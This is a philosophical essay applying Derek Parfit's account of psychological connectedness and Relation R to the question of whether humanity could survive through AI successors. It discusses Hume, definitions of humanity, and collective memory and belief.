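# Parfit's psychological connectedness applied to humanity and its possible AI successors

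## Parfit's account of what matters in survival

The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) used the term *psychological connectedness* for direct links of memory, intention, belief and character between a person at one time and a person at another. In defending an unusual view of death, he argued that these links are what matter in survival, and that being the same person as someone in the future matters little in itself, although people who want to go on living usually suppose that this is what they want. His argument concerned individual human beings, but it raises the questions of whether something similar holds for humanity as a whole and whether such links could run from humans to artificial systems that took over running civilization. Any answer has to borrow its terms from his theory about individuals, which first appears in the article *Personal Identity* (1971) and then, at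 length and with some changes of mind, in Part Three of *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

### Connections, connectedness and continuity

Parfit's theory began as a revision of John Locke's. In the seventeenth century Locke held that memory makes someone the same person over time, so that a man cannot have committed a crime unless he now remembers committing it. Parfit thought this clearly false, because people forget things they have done. He could not remember putting on his shirt that morning, for example, though he had done so.

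Parfit's account starts from direct psychological connections. Such a connection holds between a person who remembers an experience and the person who had it, or between a person who carries out an intention and the person who formed it. The persistence of a belief, desire or character trait is also a direct connection. *Psychological connectedness* is the holding of these connections, and it comes in degrees. Parfit says that several thousand of them might hold between a person today and a person yesterday, or only one, which would not be enough to make them the same person. Since nobody could plausibly say exactly how many are enough, he offers a rough threshold. There is *strong connectedness* when the direct connections across a day number at least half of those that nearly all real people have from each day to the next. *Psychological continuity* is the holding of overlapping chains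 of strong connectedness. Parfit (1973) gives the simple example of a day that someone has wholly forgotten. If on every day since then the person remembered the day before, a chain of memories still links them to the forgotten day.

Anna, a hypothetical woman, decides at 20 to become a doctor. At 50 she is a doctor and still remembers making that decision. At 80 she remembers her practice well, but she has forgotten nearly everything from the year she was 20, and her opinions and ambitions have changed. Direct connections hold between Anna at 80 and Anna at 50, and between Anna at 50 and Anna at 20, but hardly any hold between Anna at 80 and Anna at 20. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between X and Y and between Y and Z, it also holds between X and Z. Connectedness is therefore not transitive. Continuity is transitive, because a chain of connections from 20 to 50 and another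 from 50 to 80 together form a chain from 20 to 80.

A made-up example shows how connectedness can fade while continuity holds. Suppose that 4,000 direct connections hold over an ordinary day, which puts the threshold for strong connectedness at 2,000, and that every night Anna loses one in 5,000 of her remaining connections with the day she turned 20. No single night comes close to breaking the chain of continuity, yet her connections with that day fall below the threshold in under ten years. About 450 remain when she is 50, and about 50 when she is 80.

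Identity is transitive and strong connectedness is not, so identity cannot consist in strong connectedness. Anna at 80 is the same person as Anna at 20, however much she has forgotten. Parfit's psychological criterion of identity therefore appeals to continuity, which must have the right kind of cause and must not branch from one person to two. His account of what matters in survival is looser. What matters is *Relation R*, which is connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause, and Parfit counts any cause as the right kind.

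Memory is only one part of psychological connectedness. Someone with complete amnesia can keep her character and her wishes, and in another printing of the book Parfit (1984) says he would prefer amnesia to surgery that gave him "a quite different and obnoxious character".

Bishop Butler objected to Locke that people can remember only their own experiences, so memory seems to presuppose the identity it is meant to explain. The objection also threatens Parfit's account. He answered it with a wider concept taken from Sydney Shoemaker. Someone has an accurate *quasi-memory* of an experience if she seems to remember it, somebody did have it, and her apparent memory depends on that experience in the right kind of way. She need not be the person who had it. Parfit imagines that surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane, who has never been to Italy, now seems to remember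 forked lightning over Venice striking a bell-tower and the funnel of a tug. Paul remembers the same thing and has kept a newspaper report of it. Jane ought to conclude that she knows, from the inside, how the lightning looked to Paul. Similarly, a *quasi-intention* is an intention that a different person may carry out. These concepts allow Relation R to hold between two different people, and the rest of the theory depends on this.

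### Reductionism and the further fact

Two philosophers could agree on every detail of Anna's brain, body, memories and plans and still disagree about what her survival consists in. A *reductionist* thinks it consists only in such details: a brain and a body exist, certain thoughts and experiences occur, and all of these are related in certain ways. A non-reductionist thinks it also requires a *further fact*. On the best-known version of this view, a person is a soul, or Cartesian ego, a purely mental thing distinct from brain, body and experiences, and Anna at 80 is Anna at 20 because the ego is the same. Another version does without souls and holds only that identity is something beyond physical and psychological continuity, and Parfit rejects both.

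Reductionists can accept that people exist. Parfit, following David Hume, compares people to nations. France exists and Ruritania does not, but France's existence involves only its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. Parfit suggests that we can test whether someone is a reductionist about a kind of thing by asking whether they think its identity could be indeterminate. Suppose that a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If no rule settles whether it is the same club, the question may have no answer, and nobody would think they had missed some fact about the club. Parfit calls such a question *empty* because its possible answers describe the same facts in different words.

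Most people accept that there may be no definite answer to whether a club still exists, but they cannot accept this about themselves. "Am I about to die?" seems to have a yes-or-no answer in every case. Parfit thought it must have one only if each of us is a separately existing entity, such as an ego. He accepted that we might have been such entities, but thought the evidence was against it. Part of that evidence came from patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two hemispheres of the brain to treat epilepsy. Parfit interpreted these cases as showing that each patient then had two streams of consciousness and was unaware, in each, of the other.

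Parfit imagines a physics exam candidate who can split his mind at will. For ten minutes the candidate works on a different calculation with each hand. He then reunites his mind and remembers doing both, though while doing each he was unaware of doing the other. The experiences within each stream of consciousness are united, but this cannot be because they belong to the same person, since the experiences in the other stream belong to him too. Parfit's explanation is that one state of awareness covers the experiences in one stream, and another state covers those in the other. A believer in egos can still maintain that the ego is separate from anything anyone could observe or feel, but then nobody could ever know whether his own ego had survived.

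### The division argument

David Wiggins described a person who divides like an amoeba. Parfit put this case at the centre of his argument, and in *Reasons and Persons* he builds up to it in small steps.

Parfit imagines a man whose body is beyond saving and whose identical brother has a sound body but a ruined brain. Surgeons move the man's whole brain into his brother's body and connect the nerves. The person who wakes up remembers the man's life and has his character. Parfit thinks nearly everyone will agree that the man has survived, since getting a new body is only the extreme case of getting a new heart. People also survive strokes and injuries that put one hemisphere out of action. Parfit assumes that either half of this man's brain could do the work of the whole. The man would then also survive if the surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other.

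In another version of the case, the surgeons destroy none of the man's brain. He is one of triplets, both of his brothers have fatal brain damage, and the surgeons put half of his brain into each brother's body. Two people wake up, Lefty and Righty. Each seems to remember the man's life, has his character and believes he is the man.

The man may have survived as neither person, as Lefty alone, as Righty alone, or as both. It is hard to believe that he survived as neither, since either transplant by itself would have saved him. "How could a double success be a failure?", Parfit asks. Nor can he have survived as only one of them, because anything that would make him Lefty would equally make him Righty. But if he is both, then by the logic of identity Lefty is Righty. Yet the two could live at opposite ends of the earth, or play tennis together years later without recognising each other.

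A defender can insist that the tennis players are one person with two bodies and a divided mind. They could also be two people who together make up a third, as the Pope's three crowns make up one crown. Parfit thinks both descriptions are coherent but distort the concept of a person too much. He asks whether, if Lefty and Righty fought a duel and one of them died, the death would be a murder, a suicide, or one of each.

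For a reductionist, there is nothing more to discover about where the man went once we know that there will be two people, each with half of his brain and each fully continuous with him. The four answers describe the same outcome. Parfit says the best description is that the man is neither person, because one thing cannot be identical with two and picking one of them would be arbitrary.

The man needs to decide beforehand how to regard the operation. His relation to Lefty contains everything it would have contained if the other transplant had failed, and in that case he would have survived. The same is true of his relation to Righty. The only difference is that there are now two such relations. Regarding this as death would be like regarding a drug that doubles the years of one's life as death, except that here the extra years run side by side. Identity is lost, but what matters in survival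 is still present, twice over, so what matters is Relation R and not identity.

Parfit later described this case differently, though he recommended the same attitude towards it. In 1971 he thought it absurd to say that the man does not survive, and proposed a sense of "survive" in which one person can survive as two people without being either of them. By 1984 he was willing to say that the man is about to die, and that this way of dying is about as good as ordinary survival.

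Parfit also granted that the operation will probably never be possible, since surgeons could hardly divide the lower brain without damaging it. W. V. Quine complained that such arguments use words for purposes nobody has ever needed them for. Parfit (1982) replied that our words may not extend to the imagined cases but our beliefs do, since most of us are at least strongly inclined to think that even there "will it be me?" must have an all-or-nothing answer. That seems a fair reply, because the case brings out what people already assume about their own survival.

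A reductionist may still resist the last step by suggesting that uniqueness might be what gives identity its value. On Parfit's account, personal identity (PI) is Relation R plus uniqueness (U), the condition that R holds between one person now and only one person later, so PI = R + U. Parfit sets out four possibilities: R has no value without U, U adds to the value R has anyway, U makes no difference, or U reduces R's value. Division is as bad as death only if R has no value without U.

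Against the view that uniqueness (U) is decisive, Parfit appeals to the principle that what matters most in a relation must be its intrinsic nature. Uniqueness is no part of the intrinsic nature of the man's relation to Lefty. If the two transplants took place in different wings of a hospital, and someone in the far wing dropped and destroyed the second half-brain, that accident would save the man's life if U were decisive. It is very hard to believe that an accident there could matter so much to him. Parfit does give U some small weight, which can count for or against division. Lefty and Righty might find each other uncanny, would both want to write the same book, and would have to share the attention of the woman the man loved. On the other hand, one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher, if the man had wanted to be both.

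Parfit defends the principle about intrinsic nature mainly by showing how odd it would be to deny it. Some goods, such as a monopoly, do depend on having no rival. But a monopoly is valuable because of the advantage it gives over other people, and few of us want to stay alive for a reason like that. Bernard Williams started from a similar principle but reached a different conclusion. He held that whether a future person is me must depend only on the relation between us, and that psychological continuity cannot be the criterion of identity because it can branch. Parfit answers that physical criteria face the same problem, since brains can also divide, and that Williams's requirement is easy to meet once we ask about what matters instead of identity.

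### Why continuity is not enough

Parfit was less settled on how connectedness and continuity compare than his summaries suggest. In 1971 he proposed that connectedness is the more important element in survival, but admitted that this claim needed more argument than he had room for if applied to human beings. He supported it with the example of imaginary creatures that reproduce by dividing. The first creature is as close psychologically to its immediate offspring as Parfit is to himself tomorrow, and as distant from a creature many divisions later as he is from his great-great-grandson. It is continuous with both, but it would be odd to think the two relations equally good.

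When Parfit defines psychological connectedness and continuity in *Reasons and Persons*, he again calls connectedness "more important both in theory and in practice". Almost a hundred pages later, he writes that he knows of no argument that either relation matters more, and he assumes that neither does. He argues there only that continuity cannot be all that matters.

Parfit gives three reasons to think that psychological continuity is not all that matters. First, suppose that in two days' time a person will remember only what happens to her tomorrow. Her chain of memory would be unbroken, but most people would still deeply regret losing all their earlier memories. Second, a man could gradually stop loving everyone he now loves and drop all his current aims, with no break in continuity. He would have reason to mind, because he cares about these people and aims now, and because he may want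 his life to have some unity. Third, most of us value parts of our character and want to keep them, and we could lose these too without a break in continuity.

More connectedness is not always better. Parfit imagines that hypnosis rids him of his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life. This greatly reduces connectedness but leaves him better off. He draws the same lesson from fusion, in which two people become one. A man who lives for Wagner and socialism should dread fusing with a Wagner-hating Conservative, since the result would be "a tone-deaf floating voter", but fusing with someone else might improve him. The value to a person of his relation to someone later depends both on how connected they are and on what he thinks of the later person's features.

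### Whether Relation R gives a reason for concern

This leaves open whether Relation R gives anyone a reason to care specially about the future. The division argument shows that the man's relation to Lefty is as good as ordinary survival, but not how good ordinary survival is. Someone could accept every step and still conclude that, since there is no further fact, neither gives any reason for special concern.

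Parfit uses the term *extreme claim* for the view that, if reductionism is true, we have no reason to be specially concerned about our own futures. Henry Sidgwick had asked why, if a self is only a series of feelings, one part of the series should care more about another part than about any other series. Richard Swinburne, who believes in the further fact, says that continuity in itself "surely" has no value. John Perry, a reductionist, thinks that a person has some reason to prevent anybody's pain, but no additional reason to prevent his own future pain unless it would interfere with his present projects. The opposing *moderate claim* is that Relation R does give each of us a reason for special concern about our own future.

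Parfit first defended the moderate claim by pointing out that without connections of memory and intention nobody could act, plan or even think. He later called this a bad reply because of a criticism by Wachsberg. Swinburne can agree that the continuities matter greatly when the further fact accompanies them, and still hold that they have no value without it.

A better defence is that love gives people reasons to be specially concerned about their children, and these reasons don't depend on being identical with them. If love can justify special concern, perhaps Relation R can too. The extremist replies that we would still need to know why anyone should care today about what will happen later to the people he loves. The extremist can also argue that concern for others has a different quality. I may be more distressed by my child's coming pain than by my own, but I do not anticipate feeling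 it, and perhaps only the further fact could justify anticipation. The fact that everyone has special concern for their own future doesn't help the moderate either. Animals without this concern would have been less likely to pass on their genes, so we would have it whether or not it was justified.

Parfit concludes that both claims are defensible and says he has found no argument that refutes either. He reports that after he stopped believing in the further fact, he cared less about his own future, but still far more than he would about a stranger's. *Can you be selfish without a self?*, a set of teaching notes by Moore and Gottlieb, reproduces a passage in which he compares his old view to a glass tunnel with darkness at the end and says that he now lives "in the open air". The notes set this passage beside verses by Shantideva, a Buddhist writer who seems to hold something close to the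 extreme claim and draws from it a reason for compassion towards everyone.

The traditional theory of self-interest requires a rational person to care equally about all parts of his future. If the moderate claim is right, it challenges this requirement, because connectedness is one of the two grounds for that care and it weakens over long periods. Parfit first argued that whenever an important relation holds to a lesser degree, it is not irrational to think it less important. After an objection by Shelly Kagan, he accepted that this begs the question, because a critic may say that connectedness within an ordinary life is an exception. He instead claimed directly that it cannot be irrational for someone to care less about a day of pain in forty years than about one tomorrow, since he will be much less connected with the person who has the later pain. He may care less, but he is not required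 to. The discount depends on the weakening of the connections and not on the passage of time, so it hardly applies over the next month.

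## Three ways to extend the account from persons to humanity

The comparison between people and nations is older than Parfit. In the section "Of personal identity" of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume described the mind as a system of perceptions that produce, destroy and modify one another, and he thought the best comparison for it was a republic. A republic's members are united by ties of government and give rise to others who carry on the same republic. Its laws and constitution can change as well as its members. Hume thought a person can likewise change his character, impressions and ideas without losing his identity, because cause and effect still connect his parts.

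Hume also thought that the identity we ascribe to minds, ships and oaks is a fiction. The imagination moves so easily along a series of related things that we take the series for one thing. His remarks on when this happens apply well to groups. We tolerate more change in things whose nature is to change, so we call a river the same for centuries even though all its water is replaced within a day. Everyone who was alive in 1900 has since died, but nobody concludes that a different humanity has taken over. Hume describes a parish whose brick church falls to ruin and is rebuilt in free-stone and in a modern style. The two buildings share only their relation to the parishioners, but people still call them the same church. He thought this came easily partly because the old church is gone before the new one exists, so nobody sees two churches at once. It would be harder to see humans and their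 AI successors as one continuing humanity if they lived alongside each other.

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, cites Hume's comparison of the soul to a republic and applies it to real history. A nation's survival just involves certain continuities, such as those of a people and a political system. The Norman Conquest weakened these continuities in England. It may be unclear whether a nation survived the Conquest, but once we know how far the continuities were weakened, there is nothing left to find out. Parfit adds that we sometimes divide a nation's history into a series of successive nations, such as Anglo-Saxon, Medieval and Post-Imperial England, and that we could divide a person's life into successive selves for the same reason. To the protest that these are only stages of a single nation, he replies by asking about Prussia, Germany and West Germany, and says that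 we decide what counts as the same nation.

Hume and Parfit both use the group to explain the person. Extending Parfit's theory to humanity reverses the direction, and it can add the distinction between connectedness and continuity to our account of the group. Parfit himself once applied that distinction to a country. *On "The Importance of Self-Identity"* (1971) describes a Swede who is proud of his country's peaceful record. He would be greatly disturbed if Sweden had recently fought aggressive wars, but the wars of Gustavus and Karl XII do not trouble him. A critic could object that those wars are as much part of Swedish history as anything else. Parfit answers that modern Sweden is continuous with the Sweden of the Vasa kings, but that the connections are weak enough to justify the man's attitude.

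Parfit also warned against one way of comparing groups to people. Many thinkers have believed that a society is like a person, meaning that it exists over and above its members. Parfit called this the Reverse View, and thought it superficially true of societies at best and absurd about the whole of mankind. The philosopher David Gauthier had suggested that anyone who wants to maximize the welfare of mankind must suppose that mankind is a "super-person", and Parfit wanted to show that utilitarians don't need to suppose this. He thought most people are reductionists about nations but not about themselves, so those who say "nations are like people" usually believe that both have a separate existence. The extension to humanity does not need this belief, because it can compare humanity to a person as Parfit describes persons and remain reductionist about both. His charge of absurdity then doesn't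 apply to it, though the charge is still a problem for anyone who claims that humanity has a mind of its own.

### What "humanity" names

Writers on extinction disagree about what would have to persist for humanity to survive. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, points out that most people equate "human" with *Homo sapiens*, while some scholars mean our species and whatever descendants it may have. On the wider meaning, *Homo sapiens* could disappear forever without human extinction (Torres 2023). In Salon (2023), Torres criticized a group of futurist movements whose members hope that advanced AI will bring utopia, arguing that when they call for avoiding human extinction, they do not mean what most readers think they mean.

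Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, begins with the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings taken together. On this definition, humanity becomes extinct when the last human dies. She thinks few people accept this when pressed, and offers three cases to show why.

In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. A classical total utilitarian would say that a few happy lives are better than none. Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would ask what the point was, and that people who work to prevent extinction would take little comfort in a few happy survivors. In the Stupid Virus, an infection destroys everyone's ability to reason. The victims are still *Homo sapiens*, but they have no complex language, art or science. In Hell on Earth, a ruined climate or a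 totalitarian world government makes every human life wretched, and extinction might be a relief. Finneron-Burns concludes that in all three cases humanity has ended, although humans still exist.

These verdicts rest on intuitions, some firmer than others. It is hard to deny that the virus would destroy most of what people care about when they hope that humanity has a future. Hell on Earth is less convincing as a case about what humanity is. If humanity could not exist without flourishing, a sufficiently miserable century would end it, and a recovery would start it again. It seems more natural to say that humanity had survived a terrible century. Finneron-Burns recognizes that humanity might end when flourishing ends, or might continue but lose its value. Parfit's distinction between what identity consists in and what matters in survival helps keep these possibilities apart.

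The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord define humanity in ways that could include artificial minds. Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". He sees no reason to suppose that the biological concept of a species tracks what we have reason to value, and he thinks it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us. In *The Precipice*, Ord says he speaks of humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he wants the term to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. He also describes human cooperation as having formed "something greater than ourselves". *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, a forum post, objects that there may be other moral agents, now or in future, besides humanity and its descendants, and that a definition that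 starts from humanity leaves them out.

Finneron-Burns, by contrast, defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity would end if machines replaced us all, even if they did science, made art, felt emotions and lived better than we do. She also says that such a world would be no better than one in which humans had died out without successors. She admits that anyone who insists on human bodies must explain why bodies matter, apart from the capacities of the people who have them. Drawing on Bernard Williams, she answers that it may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos which species has these capacities, but it may matter to us, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

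Kinship could justify preferring a future with humans in it. It is a much weaker reason to think that a flourishing civilization of machines would be no better than an empty planet, just as a mother's love for her own children gives her no reason to think other people's children are worth nothing.

None of these definitions includes a link of memory, belief or intention between earlier and later members of humanity. Taken literally, Bostrom's would count octopuses as humanity if they evolved into a civilization ten million years after humans died out and knew nothing about us, because they would be Earth-originating intelligent life. Ord's phrase "give rise to" excludes the octopuses, but it could include a moral agent that was made in a human factory and had learned nothing from human beings. Both definitions depend mainly on what kind of being a successor is. If Parfit's account can be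 extended to humanity, how the successor is related to us will also matter.

### Generations that know nothing of each other

Psychological connectedness between generations is at issue in a case that Johann Frick describes near the end of *On the survival of humanity* (2017), which is mainly about the value humanity has for its own sake. In this case, humans continue to exist as separate generations, each of which knows nothing of earlier ones and starts from scratch. The species survives, Frick says, but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". He does not explain what humanity's survival consists in. Finneron-Burns suggests that what is lost includes people's connections to past and future people, and their knowledge of what those people have done or will do.

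The case supports a continuity view because it removes little besides the relation between generations. Frick's people have human bodies, and each generation might reason, make music and live well, so each could satisfy Finneron-Burns's definition by itself. But nobody believes anything because her grandparents discovered it, finishes what an earlier generation began, or knows anything about the dead. The missing links closely match the direct connections in Parfit's theory. A woman who woke every morning with no beliefs, plans or memories from the day before would still have the same body, but on Parfit's view she would have lost most of what matters in survival.

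Frick's verdict may have a simpler explanation. People who start from scratch will not get far in mathematics or music, so perhaps we are bothered by how little each generation can achieve. To test this, suppose a genetic accident makes everyone so quick that each generation invents writing, calculus and the string quartet by the age of thirty, and then dies without leaving a trace. Something still seems to be missing, because every quartet is lost with its composer's generation and no inquiry lasts longer than a lifetime. But the loss seems smaller than in Frick's version. Low achievement probably explains part of his verdict, and the broken links between generations explain the rest.

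A defender of AI successors needs more than this. If breaking the links between human generations destroys much of what we mean by humanity, then those links are necessary for that part of its meaning, but it does not follow that they would be enough if there were no humans.

### Three readings

The claim that humanity could be psychologically connected to its AI successors is ambiguous between three claims, which need different evidence.

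On the *person-to-person reading*, particular humans could stand in Relation R to particular artificial minds. Parfit (1982) imagines a Replica who is fully continuous with him, inherits all his memories and intentions, and takes up his life where he left off. Bostrom describes a similar case, the *upload*, in which a mind is transferred from a biological brain to a computer that emulates the brain's processes. A successful transfer would preserve the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness. Since Parfit counts any cause as the right kind, the use of a computer would not in itself rule out Relation R. This reading applies his theory unchanged to many people at once.

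On the *generational reading*, links like those in Relation R run between different individuals, from older to younger, and chains of these links make up humanity's continuity. This is close to Hume's republic. Finneron-Burns's comparison also fits, although she uses it to make a point about numbers. Humanity is unlike the Great Sphinx, which can last without anyone making another, and more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the dying ones. Parfit (1973) came near this reading when he said that it perhaps makes sense to believe we inherit our parents' commitments, though he used this to support a claim about one person's successive selves. He also observed that most of us do not think our children are bound by our commitments, and he warned that two relations with the same form need not be morally equivalent, because their content may differ. A link between a mother and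 her daughter may resemble a link between the mother and her later self without giving anyone the same reason for concern.

On the *collective reading*, humanity itself has memories, beliefs and intentions, and can stand in Relation R to a later civilization. Both people and the institutions or civilizations they belong to would then have memories.

One example shows how the three claims differ. Suppose that in 2100 the world's governments adopt a plan to refill the Aral Sea over three centuries and set up an authority to carry it out. Ines, a hydrologist, works on the plan until she dies in 2140. The last human dies in 2250, and by 2400 the sea is full.

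In one version of the story, technicians scan Ines's brain as she is dying, and an artificial mind wakes up. It seems to remember her first walk on the dry seabed, and it intends to finish her survey. No other machine has learned anything from humans, the authority collapsed long ago, and the sea is full only because the climate became wetter. Ines stands in Relation R to this mind, so the person-to-person reading is true of her. But nothing has passed from one generation to the next, and humanity's plan, if it had one, has lapsed.

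In a second version, nobody scans Ines. She teaches students, the students teach AI systems, and these systems believe her results, care about the sea for reasons they learned from people, and complete her survey. None of them seems to remember the walk, and none is related to her in the way she would have been to herself a year later. The authority has dissolved, and the systems work separately. Only the generational reading fits this version.

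In the third version the authority still exists, with its charter, its records and its resolution to refill the sea. Pumps and simple control programs carry out the resolution without believing or wanting anything. Nobody has inherited anything from Ines. But if an authority can form an intention, and if this one acted for humanity, then an intention that humanity formed in 2100 has led to its own fulfilment in 2400. This is the kind of link the collective reading requires.

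Ines could reasonably care about all three, but in different ways. The scan offers her something like survival. If she leaves behind only her students and their machines, she is in the same position as any other teacher who dies.

### An argument about replacement

Few philosophers have argued outright that Relation R could link humanity to AI successors, though Andrea Sauchelli comes close in asking whether an artificial intelligence could be one of us. Hume and Parfit supply most of the materials for such an argument without drawing its conclusion. It can be put as follows:

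1. Humanity's persistence consists in relations among people, practices and events, and involves no further fact.
2. These relations, and not identity, are what matter in its persistence.
3. They include links like those in Relation R.
4. Such links could run from humans to AI successors.
5. So replacement by successors with such links would matter less than extinction without them.

The conclusion is only comparative. Someone who accepts it can still think that replacement would be a disaster, and the conclusion does not make killing people to bring about replacement any less wrong. Nor does it imply that any successor with the right links would be acceptable, since Parfit thought that the value of being connected to a later person also depends on what that person is like.

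Some people will accept the conclusion without the argument. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, distinguishes the view that extinction is especially bad because so many flourishing lives would never be lived from the view that humanity is an existing thing of value that we should conserve. On the first view, if machines could flourish, a world full of them would be far better than an empty one, whether or not they had inherited anything from us. Derek Shiller, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, has argued that humans should engineer their own extinction to free resources for artificial beings with much better lives. The argument from Relation R gives a different reason, which would not apply equally to all successors. Machines that had taken over our sciences and unfinished projects would preserve something that equally happy machines with no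 inheritance from us would not.

The claim that humanity's persistence consists in more particular facts is the least controversial step. Most people already believe something like it about nations. As Parfit wrote in 1971, no one thinks that the question "Is it the same nation?" must always have an answer. Ord's talk of something greater than ourselves is compatible with this claim, because a republic also outlives all its citizens without being anything separate from their lives and dealings with one another. Even someone who thinks that humanity is simply a biological species can accept this step, since a species persists through relations of descent, so the dispute is over which relations count.

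That dispute bears on the claim that these relations, not identity, are what matter. Parfit defended the corresponding claim about persons by arguing that Relation R keeps its value without uniqueness. Someone with Finneron-Burns's sympathies might likewise treat humanity's survival as links between generations (L) plus human bodies (B). To reject the conclusion about replacement, they must claim that L has no value without B, which is harder to believe than that B adds value to L.

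Parfit's reply about uniqueness, that it is not part of the relation's intrinsic nature, does not work for humanness, because whether our heirs are human is part of what they are like in themselves. *Later selves and moral principles* does call bodies "morally trivial", but that passage is about the persistence of a single person, and Parfit concedes in a note that a full account could not dismiss bodies so quickly. An opponent can therefore accept everything Parfit says about Ines and her Replica and still hold that humanity's survival requires human beings.

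The argument has a different weak point on each reading. On the person-to-person reading, it is fairly easy to see how links could run to artificial minds, at least if uploading is possible, but much harder to see why humanity's persistence should consist partly in those links. Humanity has survived the deaths of all its past members without anyone being uploaded. If ten thousand people woke up in machines and humanity otherwise ended, those people would have kept what matters in their own survival. They might found a new civilization, but its continuity with ours would depend on what they passed on to later minds, which is a matter for the generational reading.

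The generational reading has much less trouble at that point, because people have always depended on what their elders believed and began. Frick's case gives some reason to think that humanity consists partly in this dependence. It is less clear whether the links between generations matter in themselves. Among humans they have nearly always come with biological kinship and shared ways of life, so we have had little chance to learn whether we would value them alone. AI successors would separate the links from both, and people might value handing things down only when they hand them down to other humans. How much could pass to machines is also an open factual question, since someone can learn from a book that Ines walked on the seabed without remembering it as she did.

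The collective reading would not require tracing links from one individual to another. If humanity itself had formed the intention to refill the Aral Sea, a later civilization could carry it out in nearly the sense in which Anna at 50 carries out what Anna at 20 decided. The weakest step is the claim that humanity's persistence includes links like those in Relation R, because it requires humanity to have mental states that could be linked. Governments and companies have procedures for making decisions, and people readily say that a company intends to open a factory. Humanity has no such procedure, and the authority in the example would act for the governments that founded it, which is not obviously the same as acting for everyone alive in 2100.

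## Whether humanity can remember, believe and intend

The collective reading requires humanity itself to have mental states, but humanity need not be a super-person of the kind Parfit rejected. Most philosophers who now defend group minds claim only that an organized group can have states that function as memories, beliefs and intentions do in a person. Memory, belief and intention each need a separate test, because a group might store information without believing anything, or have beliefs without being able to form a plan.

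### Memory

The French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs developed the modern idea of collective memory in the 1920s. He thought that people remember with the help of social frameworks, meaning the places, dates, names and stories they share with a family, a religious community or a class. A woman who recalls a childhood holiday draws on what her brothers have told her about it since, and dates it by the school she was attending. If she loses touch with her family, she will probably lose some of these memories. Halbwachs often wrote as though groups remember, but he also said that individuals do the remembering, as members of groups. A collective memory in this sense consists of many people's related memories, and it fades as the group disperses or dies.

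Halbwachs thought there was no universal memory of the human species, even if historians might seem to be writing one. He argued that every collective memory depends on a particular group with limits in space and time. French Catholics and French socialists could remember the Paris Commune of 1871 quite differently, and most Peruvians had no memory of it.

The American psychologist Daniel Wegner made a stronger case for memory that belongs to a group. In *Transactive Memory* (1987), he offered what he called an analysis of the group mind. *Transactive Memory Systems* (2013) recounts that he and two colleagues had already defined a transactive memory system as the members' individual memories together with the communication among them. Wegner compared such systems to networks of computers and described three processes that make them work. Members learn who knows what, assign new information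 to particular people, and use their knowledge of who knows what to find it again.

Suppose that Tom and Mei run a guesthouse. He looks after the guests, and she looks after the building. A plumber asks when the boiler was last serviced. Mei remembers only that a German choir was staying at the time, but Tom remembers that the choir came in the second week of May. Together they can answer a question that neither could have answered alone. If Mei died, Tom would lose access to many things he had never needed to learn.

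Huebner argues in *Transactive Memory Reconstructed* that research on how people remember past events supports a limited defence of Wegner's idea of transactive memory. But the idea is hard to apply to humanity as a whole. No single person knows how to build an airliner, and engineers manage it because they know whom to ask. A firm, or perhaps a scientific discipline, can therefore have a transactive memory. Across humanity, however, two people may each have half of an answer and never learn that the other exists, so nobody can put the halves together. Humanity seems to contain many transactive systems, some of which overlap, without being one itself.

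Humanity doesn't remember something merely because its archives record it. Suppose the Aral Sea authority has a ledger of water levels for 2107, nobody has opened it for a century, and everyone who took the measurements is dead. The ledger contains information about those levels, but nobody remembers them. Similarly, tree rings contain information about sixteenth-century droughts, but we don't think the tree remembers them.

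A defender of group memory can reply that most of Anna's memories are also idle at any given moment. They count as memories because they can come to mind when she needs them and affect what she does. An archive works similarly if it has working archivists and an institution consults it, but a sealed vault does not. This seems right, but an archivist who reads about the lightning over Venice doesn't learn how it looked, whereas Jane did. Most of what groups store is facts and skills rather than experiences.

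*Collective Memory, Group Minds, and the Extended Mind Thesis* (2005) argues that talk of collective memory often conflates different claims, two of which need separating here. Humanity may well keep information that it uses, but nothing in the work of Halbwachs or Wegner suggests that it remembers experiences. Even without such memories, humanity could have psychological connections if it had lasting beliefs.

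### Belief

The simplest account of group belief is the summative one, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* attributes to the philosopher Anthony Quinton. On this account, saying that a group believes something just means that all or most of its members believe it. A more complex version adds that the members must know this about one another.

On the simple version, humanity has many beliefs, such as that the earth is round, but these give little support to the collective reading. If civilized octopuses worked out long after our extinction that the earth is round, humanity's belief would not have persisted in them, because Parfit's connections require the right cause as well as similar content. We could add that cause by supposing that each generation learned the belief from the one before, but this would be a chain of links between individuals, which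 is the generational reading.

In *Modelling collective belief* (1987), Margaret Gilbert argues that the summative view does not fit how we ordinarily talk about what groups believe. In a later book she imagines a college whose food committee and library committee have exactly the same members. Every member thinks the college serves too much starch and knows that the others think so. The food committee may have adopted this as its opinion, while the library committee has no opinion on starch. The members' beliefs are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

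Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members have jointly committed to believing it as a body. Once each member has openly expressed readiness to take part, no one can withdraw alone. If a food committee has jointly committed to believing that the potatoes are bad, a member who praises them in a public meeting gives the others grounds to rebuke her, whatever she privately thinks. On this view, a group can therefore believe something that none of its members believes.

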